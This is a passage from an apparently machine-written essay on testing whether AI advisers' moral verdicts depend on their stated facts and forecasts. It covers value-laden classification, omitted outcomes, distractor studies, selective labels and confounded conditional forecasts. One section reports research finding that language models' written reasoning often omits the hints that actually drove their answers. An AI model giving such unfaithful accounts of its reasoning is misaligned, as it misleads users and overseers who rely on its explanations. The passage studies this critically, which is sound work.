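Nobody repeated the experiment. The 1990 panel had new standards meant to make classification clearer, but its members still disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote.

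A pathologist who treats borderline growths as harmless will seldom report a tumor that isn't there, but will miss some real ones. Dioxin will then look safer than it is, and regulators may allow too much of it. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading. A pathologist who treats borderline growths as tumors will make the opposite mistake, and industry will pay for unnecessary precautions. Douglas argues that someone who can foresee these consequences ought to weigh them when a slide is ambiguous.

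The doses could not be hidden from the pathologists with these slides, because livers from the two higher-dose groups also showed signs of poisoning that any pathologist would recognize. Those groups had most of the borderline cases. If the doses could have been hidden, a strict or lenient pathologist would have treated every group alike, and the differences between groups would have been about right.

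The three readings agree more than their raw counts suggest. The highest dose raises the tumor rate above that of the controls by about 58 percentage points in the first reading, 52 in the second and 34 in the third. All three show a statistically significant increase at both of the higher doses. So the claim that these doses cause liver tumors in rats holds under every reading, but the estimate of how many they cause depends on which reading is used. When the competing classifications are known, a scientist can publish the result under each of them, but often they aren't known. Epidemiologists rely on death certificates, for example, and nobody has good figures for how often the certificates are wrong about rare cancers.

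The disagreement is wider at low doses. A study with 50 rats in each group can't detect a 1% rise in cancer, and a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s. So scientists must assume either that dioxin is harmless below some threshold or that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

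Suppose an AI system had predicted that two-thirds of the rats on the highest dose would develop tumors. The prediction would have looked excellent in 1978 and poor in 1990, even though the rats were the same. To score such a forecast fairly, one has to choose the rule for classifying slides, and who will apply it, before anyone looks at them. Douglas thinks values help determine which errors to risk, but that wanting a hypothesis to be true is no evidence for it.

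### Defining well-being before predicting it

Suppose an AI system advises a man against taking a better-paid job with a long commute, because it predicts that the job would lower his well-being. He takes the job. A year later he is irritable most evenings, but he rates his life as a whole at 8 out of 10, up from 6. Was the prediction correct?

Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, describes three definitions of well-being that psychologists use: a favorable balance of good feelings over bad ones, satisfaction with one's life overall, and flourishing, which includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. The system was probably right by the first definition and wrong by the second, and nobody has yet asked the man enough questions to apply the third.

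She calls a statement like "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" a mixed claim. It is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or correlation, but the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. (Scanlon's mixed claims are the reverse, normative claims that depend on facts.) The definition limits what researchers can discover. If they measure life satisfaction, they can't count a constant complainer as doing well, and if they measure only feelings, they can't count a tormented artist, even one who gladly endorses her life.

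The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished between endorsing an ideal and estimating how far something fits it. Following him, a scientist could rewrite every mixed claim as a conditional, such as "if well-being is a balance of good feelings over bad, long commutes lower it." People who reject the definition can still accept the conditional. Alexandrova objects that someone must still choose which conditionals to study. Ordinary people disagree about what well-being is, and some traditions equate it with knowledge of God or a meditative state, so scientists could not study every theory. They also cannot just leave the choice to philosophers, because new value judgments keep arising during the research. For example, a researcher who sees divorce purely as a loss will measure loneliness soon afterwards, while one who sees it as a possible transformation will follow people for years. Alexandrova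 adds that scientists learn about values from the facts they study, and that a strict division of labor would waste this knowledge.

*Values in science* (Peters 2020) defends the conditionals. If researchers fix the definition at the start and keep it explicit, their results are true or false regardless of whether they endorse the values behind it. They could use the definition that most people in a community accept, or report how many accept each one. Peters adds that philosophers or elected officials who ignored what scientists had learned about values would be doing their own jobs badly.

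I think Peters is right for the purpose of grading forecasts. Once we know that "well-being" means the man's answer to a particular question on a particular date, his answer settles the forecast. But Alexandrova is right that the agreement on what "well-being" means has to cover details such as whether we ask him on a Monday evening or on holiday. She also names two dangers that apply to AI systems. One is inattention, when experts do not notice the value judgment they have made. She quotes a British Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means!" The other is imposition, when experts use a definition that the people under study have good reason to reject. A system that told the man only that his well-being would fall would make the first mistake and possibly the second. It could avoid both by asking him what he wanted from the next few years.

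### Leaving out the outcome that matters

An adviser can also use clear definitions, get everything right and still mislead, simply by not mentioning something.

Suppose a council is deciding whether to close an old care home and move its residents to a new building across town. One AI system makes ten forecasts about costs, falls and infections after a move, and recommends moving. Another makes ten about family visits, friendships and whether the residents will feel at home, and recommends staying. Both systems give each of their forecasts a probability of 80%. The council closes the home, and eight of each system's ten forecasts come true. Any rule that scores forecasts only on their probabilities and results gives the two systems the same score, even though their recommendations were opposite.

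Real experts also leave out morally important facts while saying nothing false. Economists call an allocation Pareto optimal if no transfer could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Dupré imagines that he owns everything in the world and enjoys owning all of it. Giving a crust of bread to a starving child would spoil his enjoyment, so the allocation is Pareto optimal. An economist who reports only on efficiency could describe that world accurately without mentioning the child.

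Some omissions rest on a factual claim. Douglas notes that for most of the 1970s and 1980s, regulators concentrated on cancer because they thought it was the most sensitive sign of harm from any chemical. If they were right, limits strict enough to control cancer would also control every other effect, and little was lost by leaving the others out. Whether this is true of dioxin is debated, but toxicologists can investigate it.

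The best remedy is for the people affected to list the outcomes and for every system to be asked to forecast each one. In the care-home case, this would also show why each system left out what it did. If the first system forecasts family visits well when asked, it could predict the loss of visits but gave it little weight or never mentioned it. If it forecasts them poorly, it could not predict what a move does to people. Only the second failing will show up in its score. Even a long list may omit an effect nobody thought of, or one that matters only to people nobody asked.

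### Value entanglement in language models

These difficulties would arise with any adviser. A language model may have another if its moral assessment of a situation distorts its answers to non-moral questions. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and from economic value.

The researchers began with 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral, such as selling fake cancer medicine, to very moral, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. They wrote four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, for a total of 68 sentences. They made a second set of 68 by adding an irrelevant object at four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices a $25 Casio watch on the nurse's wrist in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another. Morality was thus almost unrelated to grammar in the first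 set and to price in the second. Volunteers rated morality and grammar almost independently in the first set, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two ratings.

Several models with downloadable weights did much worse. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B. When rating grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water. Closed models did not show this effect.

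In some closed models, moral judgments did influence ratings of economic value. GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.61 with the logarithm of the real price and 0.46 with people's moral ratings of the act. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.28. For Qwen2.5 7B, they were 0.30 and 0.73, so its ratings followed the morality of the act much more closely than the price of the object. The influence ran only in this direction, since the models' moral ratings closely matched people's and neither bad grammar nor an expensive watch affected them much.

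Cho and colleagues also changed the internal activity of three open models. They took the average activity for sentences about good acts, subtracted the average for bad acts, and treated the difference as the direction in which the model represents morality. When they reversed the activity along that direction while Qwen2.5 7B was rating economic value, the correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgments, although removing it instead of reversing it did not work reliably.

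The price of a watch is a fact, so it is worrying that mentioning a crime nearby can change a model's answer. If the same thing happens with forecasts, a model's probabilities could shift towards the verdict it already favors, but the study did not test forecasts. It also compared the economic ratings with shop prices, not with people's ratings, so we don't know how well people would have done. The results also vary a good deal between models. For Gemma 3 27B, the correlation of economic ratings with morality was only 0.14. Cho and colleagues saw no entangled behavior in large closed models, though they did find entanglement in related models that convert text into numbers for search and comparison.

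### Agreeing on the terms beforehand

The council can still test the two systems properly, but it would first have to combine their lists of outcomes and ask residents and families what is missing. It might count a fall if a nurse records it. It might count a resident as feeling at home if, six months after the move, she answers 4 or 5 on a five-point question asked by someone from outside the home. If the families reject that definition, the council can add theirs as a separate question. It would also name someone to settle doubtful cases without seeing the forecasts. Both systems would then give a probability for every outcome.

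Council members who disagree about everything else can now accept the results, because each forecast has an answer that does not depend on who wanted the home to close. The scores measure how well each system predicts these outcomes under these definitions, but the council must still decide how to weigh falls against lost friendships.

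## Whether the verdict depends on the facts given for it

A council that takes these precautions will learn which system forecasts better, but not whether either system would have given different advice if its forecasts had been the opposite. Suppose one system recommends the move on the grounds that residents will fall less often in the new building, but would have recommended it even if it had forecast more falls. Even a perfect forecast about falls would not help the council decide whether to trust that system's advice.

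### The change-the-fact test

A simple test shows whether a premise is decisive, that is, whether the recommendation would change if the premise were false:

1. Take a factual claim that the adviser gives in support of the recommendation.
2. Suppose that it is false, and say what is true instead.
3. Leave every other fact, weight and prohibition as it was.
4. Ask for the recommendation again.

The AI system advised the woman to refuse to lend her friend the rent because a refusal would get him into a clinic. She can ask what it would have advised if he were going to put off treatment whatever she did. If it answers that she should then lend him the money, its advice depended on the prediction, and the prediction's failure undermines the advice. If it still advises her to refuse, perhaps because he would spend the money on heroin, she can learn little about whether the advice was good from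 whether he entered the clinic.

Step 2 is to find out what is true instead, because a prediction can be false without changing the recommendation. For example, the friend might enter the clinic after five weeks instead of four. A forecast can also be badly wrong without crossing the break-even probability, at which the recommendation switches. If the system would advise refusing whenever the chance of treatment is above 30%, forecasts of 60% and 45% lead to the same advice.

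Changing one fact at a time can fail to show that a verdict depends on the facts. Suppose the woman has two good reasons to refuse the loan. A refusal will get her friend into treatment, and she needs the money for her own rent. Either reason is enough, so she should still refuse if only one of them is false. But if both are false, she should lend him the money. When an adviser gives several separate reasons, it is therefore worth checking whether the verdict would change if all of them were false.

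Neapolitan (1983), in *Support for and Opposition to Capital Punishment*, in effect applied the test to college students. He divided them into those who opposed the death penalty, those who supported it only if it deterred murder, and those who would support it even if it did not. A study showing that executions deter nobody should change the minds of the students who supported it only as a deterrent, but not the minds of the unconditional supporters. The opponents would have to be asked a further question, since some might accept executions that saved enough lives and others would reject them however many lives they saved.

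### How much moral disagreement is factual

The same test can classify moral disagreements. A disagreement is factual if it would disappear once both sides agreed about the non-moral facts, and fundamental otherwise. If most moral disagreements are factual, checking the facts should settle many of them.

Widespread moral disagreement is awkward for moral realists, who believe that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them, because people investigating the same moral facts ought to come closer to agreement over time. Richard Boyd, a realist, replied in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) that agreement on non-moral matters would remove almost all disagreement about everyday moral questions. David Brink argued similarly in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), although he allowed that a few disputes might have no answer because the considerations on each side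 tie. Boyd's claim is plausible for many policy disputes. For example, people who disagree about a minimum wage mostly agree that poverty is bad, but disagree about how many jobs the law would eliminate.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), pointed out that Boyd and Brink were predicting what better-informed people would think, and looked for evidence against that prediction. One of their cases comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s. Brandt reported that children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and that adults did not object. He looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or that they are compensated in an afterlife. He found none, and concluded that the Hopi and his readers had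 a basic disagreement about how people may treat animals.

Doris and Plakias also used an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who sent American employers a letter from an invented job applicant. The applicant admitted killing a man who had boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. Employers in the South and West answered more sympathetically than employers in the North, but responses to a similar letter about car theft did not differ by region.

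Neither case is conclusive. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objected to Brandt that an outsider can rarely know enough about how people understand a practice to rule out a factual difference. The employers in Nisbett and Cohen's study all read the same letter, but they may have disagreed about how likely such a man was to be violent at work, a factual question the letter left open. A realist can always suppose that one more undiscovered factual difference explains the disagreement. This makes the general claim very hard to refute, but also less useful to someone who has to decide whether evidence would settle a particular dispute. That person has to run the test on the dispute itself.

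### Predictions about emancipation and women lawyers

In old disputes we can at least see how the predictions turned out. Elizabeth Anderson's 2014 lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* treats Britain's abolition of slavery as a practical test of earlier claims. Defenders of slavery predicted that freed people in the West Indies would not work unless forced to and would attack the white minority. Many abolitionists predicted that free workers would produce more sugar than enslaved ones.

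Parliament ended slavery there in 1834, although most freed people had to serve as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The predicted massacres did not happen. Freed people worked, but many left the plantations to farm their own plots. Jamaica's sugar output roughly halved, so planters called the experiment a failure.

The abolitionists were wrong about sugar, at least in Jamaica, but hardly anyone now thinks that this counts against abolition. The sugar forecast was useful for winning over Parliament, but it was not a decisive premise for committed abolitionists, few of whom would have restored slavery to get the sugar back. The forecast of massacre was decisive for anyone who had opposed emancipation only out of fear of bloodshed, and such a person should have changed sides when the forecast proved wrong. A planter who believed that he was entitled to own people could read the same reports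 without changing his conclusion.

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run effects of AI, has observed that in disputes over women's entry into the professions, false factual claims were combined with claims about values. The two were closely linked in an 1873 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to keep Myra Bradwell out of the legal profession, although she had passed the bar examination. Justice Joseph Bradley wrote in a concurring opinion that the "natural and proper timidity and delicacy" of women made them unfit for many occupations. He added that a woman's mission was to be a wife and mother, and that this was "the law of the Creator".

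Anyone who watches women argue cases can see that the claim about timidity is false, but such observation does not test the claim about the Creator. The factual claim was probably not decisive for Bradley himself either. He admitted that many women were unmarried and free of the duties he had in mind, but answered that the law could not be based on exceptions. Readers who did not share his theology relied more on the claim about timidity, so its failure should have mattered more to them.

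We pick such examples knowing which side won, and people with the better cause also make false predictions, as the abolitionists did about sugar. A failed prediction counts against a moral position only to the extent that the position depended on it.

### Facts that people fit to their verdicts

People often reach a verdict before they find reasons for it. In *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 residents of Northern California. Of these, 58.8% favored the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and the rest were undecided. Most knew little about the factual issues, and they said their attitude would stay the same if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. When asked for their reasons, they tended to endorse every one that agreed with their position, which suggests that their attitude had not come from any single reason.

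Other surveys have found more willingness to change. In a 1991 Gallup poll, 76% of Americans favored the death penalty, but only 52% did when asked to suppose that new evidence showed it did not deter murder, so deterrence was decisive for about a third of the supporters. But both surveys asked people to predict how they would respond to evidence, without showing them any. People who expect to be open-minded may find fault with the evidence when they see it, as MacCoun's students did with the studies of executions.

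People's beliefs about consequences can also shift to fit their moral views. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked over 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. As described in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* (Liu, Wojcik and Ditto), participants first said how wrong each practice was in itself, for example whether the death penalty is wrong even if it prevents violent crime. They then answered questions about benefits and harms, such as whether executions deter crime and how often courts convict innocent people. On all four issues, the more wrong people thought a practice was in itself, the less benefit and the more harm they expected from it, and few said that a practice was wrong but effective.

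That pattern may only mean that people condemned a practice because they thought it did harm, and ignored the request to set consequences aside. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment. They measured people's moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment, gave them an essay arguing that it is inherently moral or inherently immoral, and measured the beliefs again. Neither essay mentioned costs or benefits. Readers of the essay against the death penalty came to see it as more immoral, and also as preventing less crime and killing more innocent people. Readers of the essay in favor shifted both their moral and factual beliefs in the opposite direction.

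A moral claim is sometimes evidence for a fact. In Fletcher's example, a knowledgeable friend who says that eating fish is wrong gives you reason to think that fish feel pain. But this works only when the speaker's moral view depends on the fact. These essays argued that the death penalty was right or wrong whatever its effects, and their readers learned nothing new from them about crime or the courts. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto (2018), in *What is right is right*, call the process factualization. It occurs across the political spectrum, though according to a commentary by the Cultural Cognition Project, Liu and Ditto found it modestly stronger among conservatives.

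Barron, Becker and Huck (2021), in *Motivated political reasoning*, found a similar result without trying to persuade anyone. In January 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans (1,500 according to the abstract, 1,863 according to the methods section) and gave each person one of four versions of a questionnaire. In one version, people first rated their agreement with six moral statements, such as "It is wrong to eat animals", and then judged how likely six related factual statements were to be true, such as "Animals feel less pain than humans". In another, people saw only the factual statements.

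Overall, people who had answered the moral questions gave nearly the same factual answers as people who had not (p = 0.09 for the difference). But when Barron and colleagues separated left from right, as they had planned in advance, they found that answering the moral questions first nearly doubled the factual gap between the two sides. In a third version, people could see while answering that they would also have to decide how much of $3 to give to a related charity, and they did not shift towards beliefs that would have excused them from giving.

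The moral questions may have worked partly by reminding people which party they supported, since their beliefs moved towards the average on their own side. The effect would then reflect loyalty as much as values, but that would be no more reassuring, because the same person still gave a different estimate of animal pain depending on the questions on the previous page.

Values can also shift to fit a decision. Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, asked 251 people in Britain to imagine leading a developing country and deciding whether to approve a coal mine. Before and after deciding, participants rated 14 claims, some factual (the mine would create many jobs) and others evaluative (the environment should be the government's main concern). Everyone read the same arguments from the same two advisers. People who approved the mine came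 to favor the claims supporting it more, and people who rejected it shifted the other way. So if someone asks an adviser for probabilities and value weights after the decision, both may already have shifted to fit it.

*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which participants treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence did not support, such as that a friend accused of a crime is innocent. Such loyalty may be admirable in a friend, but it is a defect in an adviser whose forecasts other people will rely on.

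### Verdicts that move when the facts do not

A good adviser should also give the same verdict when only something irrelevant changes, which is the reverse of the change-the-fact test. People often fail to do this. Ringel and colleagues describe an experiment on whether it is acceptable to kill one man to save a hundred. Liberals were significantly more willing to sacrifice a white man for 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra than to sacrifice a black man for 100 members of the New York Philharmonic. Conservatives were more even-handed about that case, but forgave unintended civilian deaths more readily when American forces caused them than when Iraqi forces did.

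Until recently, few researchers tested whether AI systems' moral verdicts depend on the facts given for them. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, but only 23 examined whether models identified and weighed the relevant features of a case, and only three examined whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

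*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), one of the larger recent tests, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways: spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning strangers into family. The available actions and the basic outcomes stayed the same. Most rewrites made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option.

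The family version changes a fact, and whether that fact is relevant is a moral question. Someone who thinks we owe more to our relatives will say that the models were right to respond to it. The other two rewrites mainly add emphasis. The original story already stated that the hostages would be saved, so a verdict that changes because the text repeats this does not depend on the facts alone. The same rewrites also influenced people in a survey of 132, raising the rate at which they chose to break the rule by 12.2 points for family, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for explicit benefits. Most models, by contrast, reacted most strongly to the explicit benefits.

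Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, morally irrelevant texts before moral questions. The texts described such things as a foul smell, a pleasant picnic or getting ready for work. Even in easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the moral action. Most of that drop came from adding any text at all, since across the models unpleasant texts lowered the figure by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did. The emotion itself had a large effect in another set of everyday situations, where Gemma 3 4B was 48 points more likely to call an act wrong after an unpleasant text than after no text, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one.

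Most of these models are very small. GPT-4.1 was the only large one that Shaw and colleagues tested, and it is now old. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that induced emotions reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgments, with smaller effects in more capable models. The problem may therefore be shrinking, though people who use cheap models could still encounter it.

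It is also sometimes hard to tell which details are irrelevant. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on stories in which a narrator describes a conflict and the model decides who was at fault. When the narrator added that other people had said he or she was wrong, verdicts shifted by 4.3 percentage points. Other people's disapproval is weak evidence that the narrator has left something out, so a small shift seems reasonable.

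Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They used the same distracting texts, along with irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories, on 1,000 cases and eight models, but asked each model to list the morally relevant features of the case instead of giving a verdict. The distractions changed how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

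The two findings are compatible, because a model can list the right considerations and still reach a verdict that depends on something else. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write checklists of what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, and compared them with philosophers' checklists. Three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Llama 3.2 3B, the same version and size as the model that became 30 points less likely to do the right thing after reading an unpleasant text, covered 81.2%. It could evidently identify the relevant considerations, but its choices did not reliably depend on them.

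These experiments show that some verdicts change too easily. None of them changes a fact that plainly matters, such as how many hostages will die, to check whether the verdict changes when it should. An adviser whose verdict never changed would pass most of them, but that would be just as bad a sign if the adviser claimed to be weighing consequences.

### Why the stated reasons are not enough

The system's explanation may not show which facts it relied on, because models can leave out what produced their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that defended the choice without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that reason at length before answering.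 When a hint in the question had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

Those were ordinary multiple-choice questions, but there are similar doubts about moral ones. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) argues that the high-minded appeals to principle common in models' moral explanations may be a style picked up in training, and poor evidence of how the model reached its verdict. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) put more than 600 trolley problems to several models. The models tended to appeal to duties in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but shifted notably towards consequences in the explanations they gave afterwards.

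An explanation written after a verdict may feature a prediction that had little to do with it, much as Liu and Ditto's readers found practical reasons for a view they had formed on other grounds. A user could check the prediction, find that it came true, and trust the advice for a reason that played little part in it. The change-the-fact test avoids this problem because it compares the verdicts given before and after a fact is changed, without relying on the system's explanations.

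### A blind test for the forecast

The test shows whether a model's verdict depends on its forecast, but the model may have adjusted the forecast to fit the verdict, much as moral content distorted some models' ratings of grammar and price in Cho and colleagues' study. None of the studies above compares a model's forecasts of the same event with and without a moral question attached.

A user can make that comparison with little effort. The woman would proceed like this:

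1. In one session, she describes her friend's situation and asks what she ought to do. She also asks for the probability that he will enter a clinic within 30 days if she refuses him the rent, and if she lends it.
2. In a fresh session, with any memory of earlier conversations switched off, she gives the same facts and asks for the same two probabilities. She leaves out whether she ought to lend the money, which choice she prefers and what the system said before.
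3. In another fresh session, she asks for the probabilities together with an unrelated task, such as planning a week's meals. Shaw and colleagues' neutral texts show why she needs this: extra text can change an answer even when it has no moral content.
4. She repeats each version about 20 times and compares the averages.

Suppose the advice sessions give a 60% chance of treatment if she refuses and 20% if she lends, while the blind sessions give 35% and 25%. The apparent benefit of refusing drops from 40 percentage points to 10. If she thinks refusing is justified only when it raises his chance of treatment by at least 25 points, the blind figures reverse the recommendation.

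She repeats the sessions because the same model may give different numbers to the same question. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 20 has a standard error of 10/√20, or about 2.2 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3.2. A drop from 60% to 35% is much too large to be chance, but a drop from 60% to 56% could easily be chance. She should also ask for the number the same way each time. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how wording and answer format affect models' probabilities, notes that models asked for a single figure tend to give answers near the extremes. She could instead have the model list five candidate probabilities with weights and take the weighted average.

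The coal mine study supports leaving the moral question out entirely when asking for the facts, at least for people. In its second experiment, with 600 students, some participants read about the mine but were not asked for a judgment until they had rated the claims again. Their ratings still moved towards the side they later chose. So asking for the facts before the verdict is not enough if the adviser already knows what the decision is. Other students read about the country's coal, its poverty and the environment without learning that anyone had to choose between them, and their ratings did not divide in that way.

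A gap between the two sets of forecasts does not show which is more accurate. The moral question may carry information, since a woman who asks whether to refuse a friend may have lent him money before. If so, she should state that in the blind session and see whether the gap closes. The absence of a gap does not prove that the forecast is independent either, because a system given details about heroin and overdue rent may guess her question. She can make this less likely by describing the friend in the third person, as in a case file. Both sets of forecasts could still be wrong in the same direction, which she can find out only by waiting to see what he does.

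She can then give the blind figures back to the system in a new session, tell it to assume they are correct, and ask again what she ought to do. She can also raise the assumed benefit of refusing from zero to 90 points to find where the recommendation switches. If it never switches, the recommendation did not depend on the prediction about the clinic, and the remaining question is what she owes her friend.

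## Which predictions can be checked, and when

The woman will learn less than she might expect by waiting to see what her friend does. Suppose again that the system put his chance of going to treatment at 60% if she refused to lend him the money and 20% if she lent it. If she refuses and he doesn't go, that counts a little against the 60% estimate. Nothing can now count for or against the 20% estimate, because she never lent him the money.

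Her decision depended on the gap between the two numbers, so she needed a causal forecast, which predicts the difference an action would make compared with not taking it. Most moral advice needs one. Public forecasting records consist mostly of plain forecasts, such as whether a party will win an election. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the best AI systems now score about as well on plain forecasts as the best human forecasters. They may be worse at causal forecasts.

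The table below runs from the claims that are easiest to test to those that are hardest.

| Kind of claim | Example | When observation can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | The friend owes two months' rent | Now, by calling his landlord |
| Plain forecast | The landlord will file for eviction by the 30th | On the 30th |
| Conditional forecast | If he loses the flat, he will enter a clinic within a month | A month after he loses it, if he does |
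| Causal forecast | Refusing him the rent makes treatment more likely than lending it | Never in a single case, but sometimes across many |
| Very unlikely or distant outcome | A dam will fail this year; a new law will benefit people in 2300 | After thousands of similar cases, or too late to help |
| Claim that no agreed observation settles | Lobsters feel pain in boiling water | Perhaps never |

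The order is only rough. A plain forecast about the year 2100 is harder to check than a causal claim about aspirin, which researchers can test on thousands of people.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

A court can learn whether a defendant would return for her hearing only if it releases her before trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes such data as selectively labeled because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes.

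Missing outcomes can make a bad forecaster look good. Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the court's records, but 50 of them come to court with a relative who promises to bring them back. The judge releases those 50, and 5 miss their hearing. A system trained on the records will predict that 10% of such defendants miss their hearings. But if 20 of the other 50 would also have missed theirs, the true rate for the whole group is 25%. The records will never reveal the error, because they contain outcomes only for the defendants the judge released.

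Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial remedy called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It works like this:

1. Find a court that assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees similar defendants. Say that a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 and a strict one releases 80.
2. Take the 90 whom the lenient judge released. The court knows what all of them did.
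3. Let the algorithm detain the 10 it considers riskiest, which leaves 80.
4. Count how many of those 80 missed a hearing, and compare them with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

If 8 of the 80 people the algorithm chose to release missed a hearing, compared with 12 of those the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better, and the comparison doesn't require guessing what a detained person would have done. But the method provides no evidence about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained, so it can't test a proposal to release more people than the most lenient judge does.

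A 2018 study of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues also relied on the nearly random assignment of cases. In its simulations, an algorithm far simpler than today's AI systems could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are estimates for a policy that no court had adopted, so they depend on the assumptions used to fill in outcomes that were never observed.

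### When a conditional forecast misleads about causes

When a system is asked "what will happen if she refuses?", its answer may describe what is likely given that she refuses, which can differ from what refusing would cause. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains the difference with an election. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes even if the Democrats do no harm, because a bad economy under a Republican president helps them win and may last into the following year.

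Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose the economy before the election is equally likely to be weak or strong. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 20% if it is strong. Whoever wins, there is a 60% chance of a bad economy the next year after a weak one and a 20% chance after a strong one. Then:

- If the Democrats win, the chance of a bad economy is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 52%.
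- If the Republicans win, it is (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 28%.

In this example, both conditional forecasts are exactly right and differ by 24 points, even though electing Democrats has no effect.

The same confusion occurs in medicine. People with plenty of vitamin D die less often, but *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* points out that they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that the vitamin itself helps only a little, if at all. Hanson's carbon tax markets have the same problem. If legislatures pass such taxes mostly in good times, speculators will pay more for the asset in the market where the tax passes, even if they think the tax does nothing. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight therefore compares conditional markets to observational studies, and *Prediction Markets are Confounded* constructs a case in which a society governed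 by such markets makes the wrong choice.

The woman's system could make the same mistake. Perhaps families tend to refuse money once they have found the person a place in a clinic. Treatment would then often follow refusal in the stories the system learned from, even if refusing didn't cause it.

One remedy is to hold the other causes fixed. In the election example, this means asking separately about a weak economy and a strong one. The chance of a bad year is then 60% in the weak economy and 20% in the strong one, whoever wins, so the apparent effect disappears. Forecasters at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, told Alexander that an AI system could do this for many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human, but an AI system would only need more computing. At least one company already tries something similar, though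 nobody has published a study of how well it works.

Someone still has to think of the right variables, and adding the wrong one can distort the estimate. If the woman controls for whether her friend loses his flat, she removes part of the effect she wants to measure, because losing the flat is one way her refusal might push him into treatment.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose the woman tells her friend that the system gives him a 60% chance of getting treatment. He might go to prove that he can, or relax because the odds sound good. Either way, the forecast has affected the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative. According to a 2023 survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough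 authority would change how people behaved.

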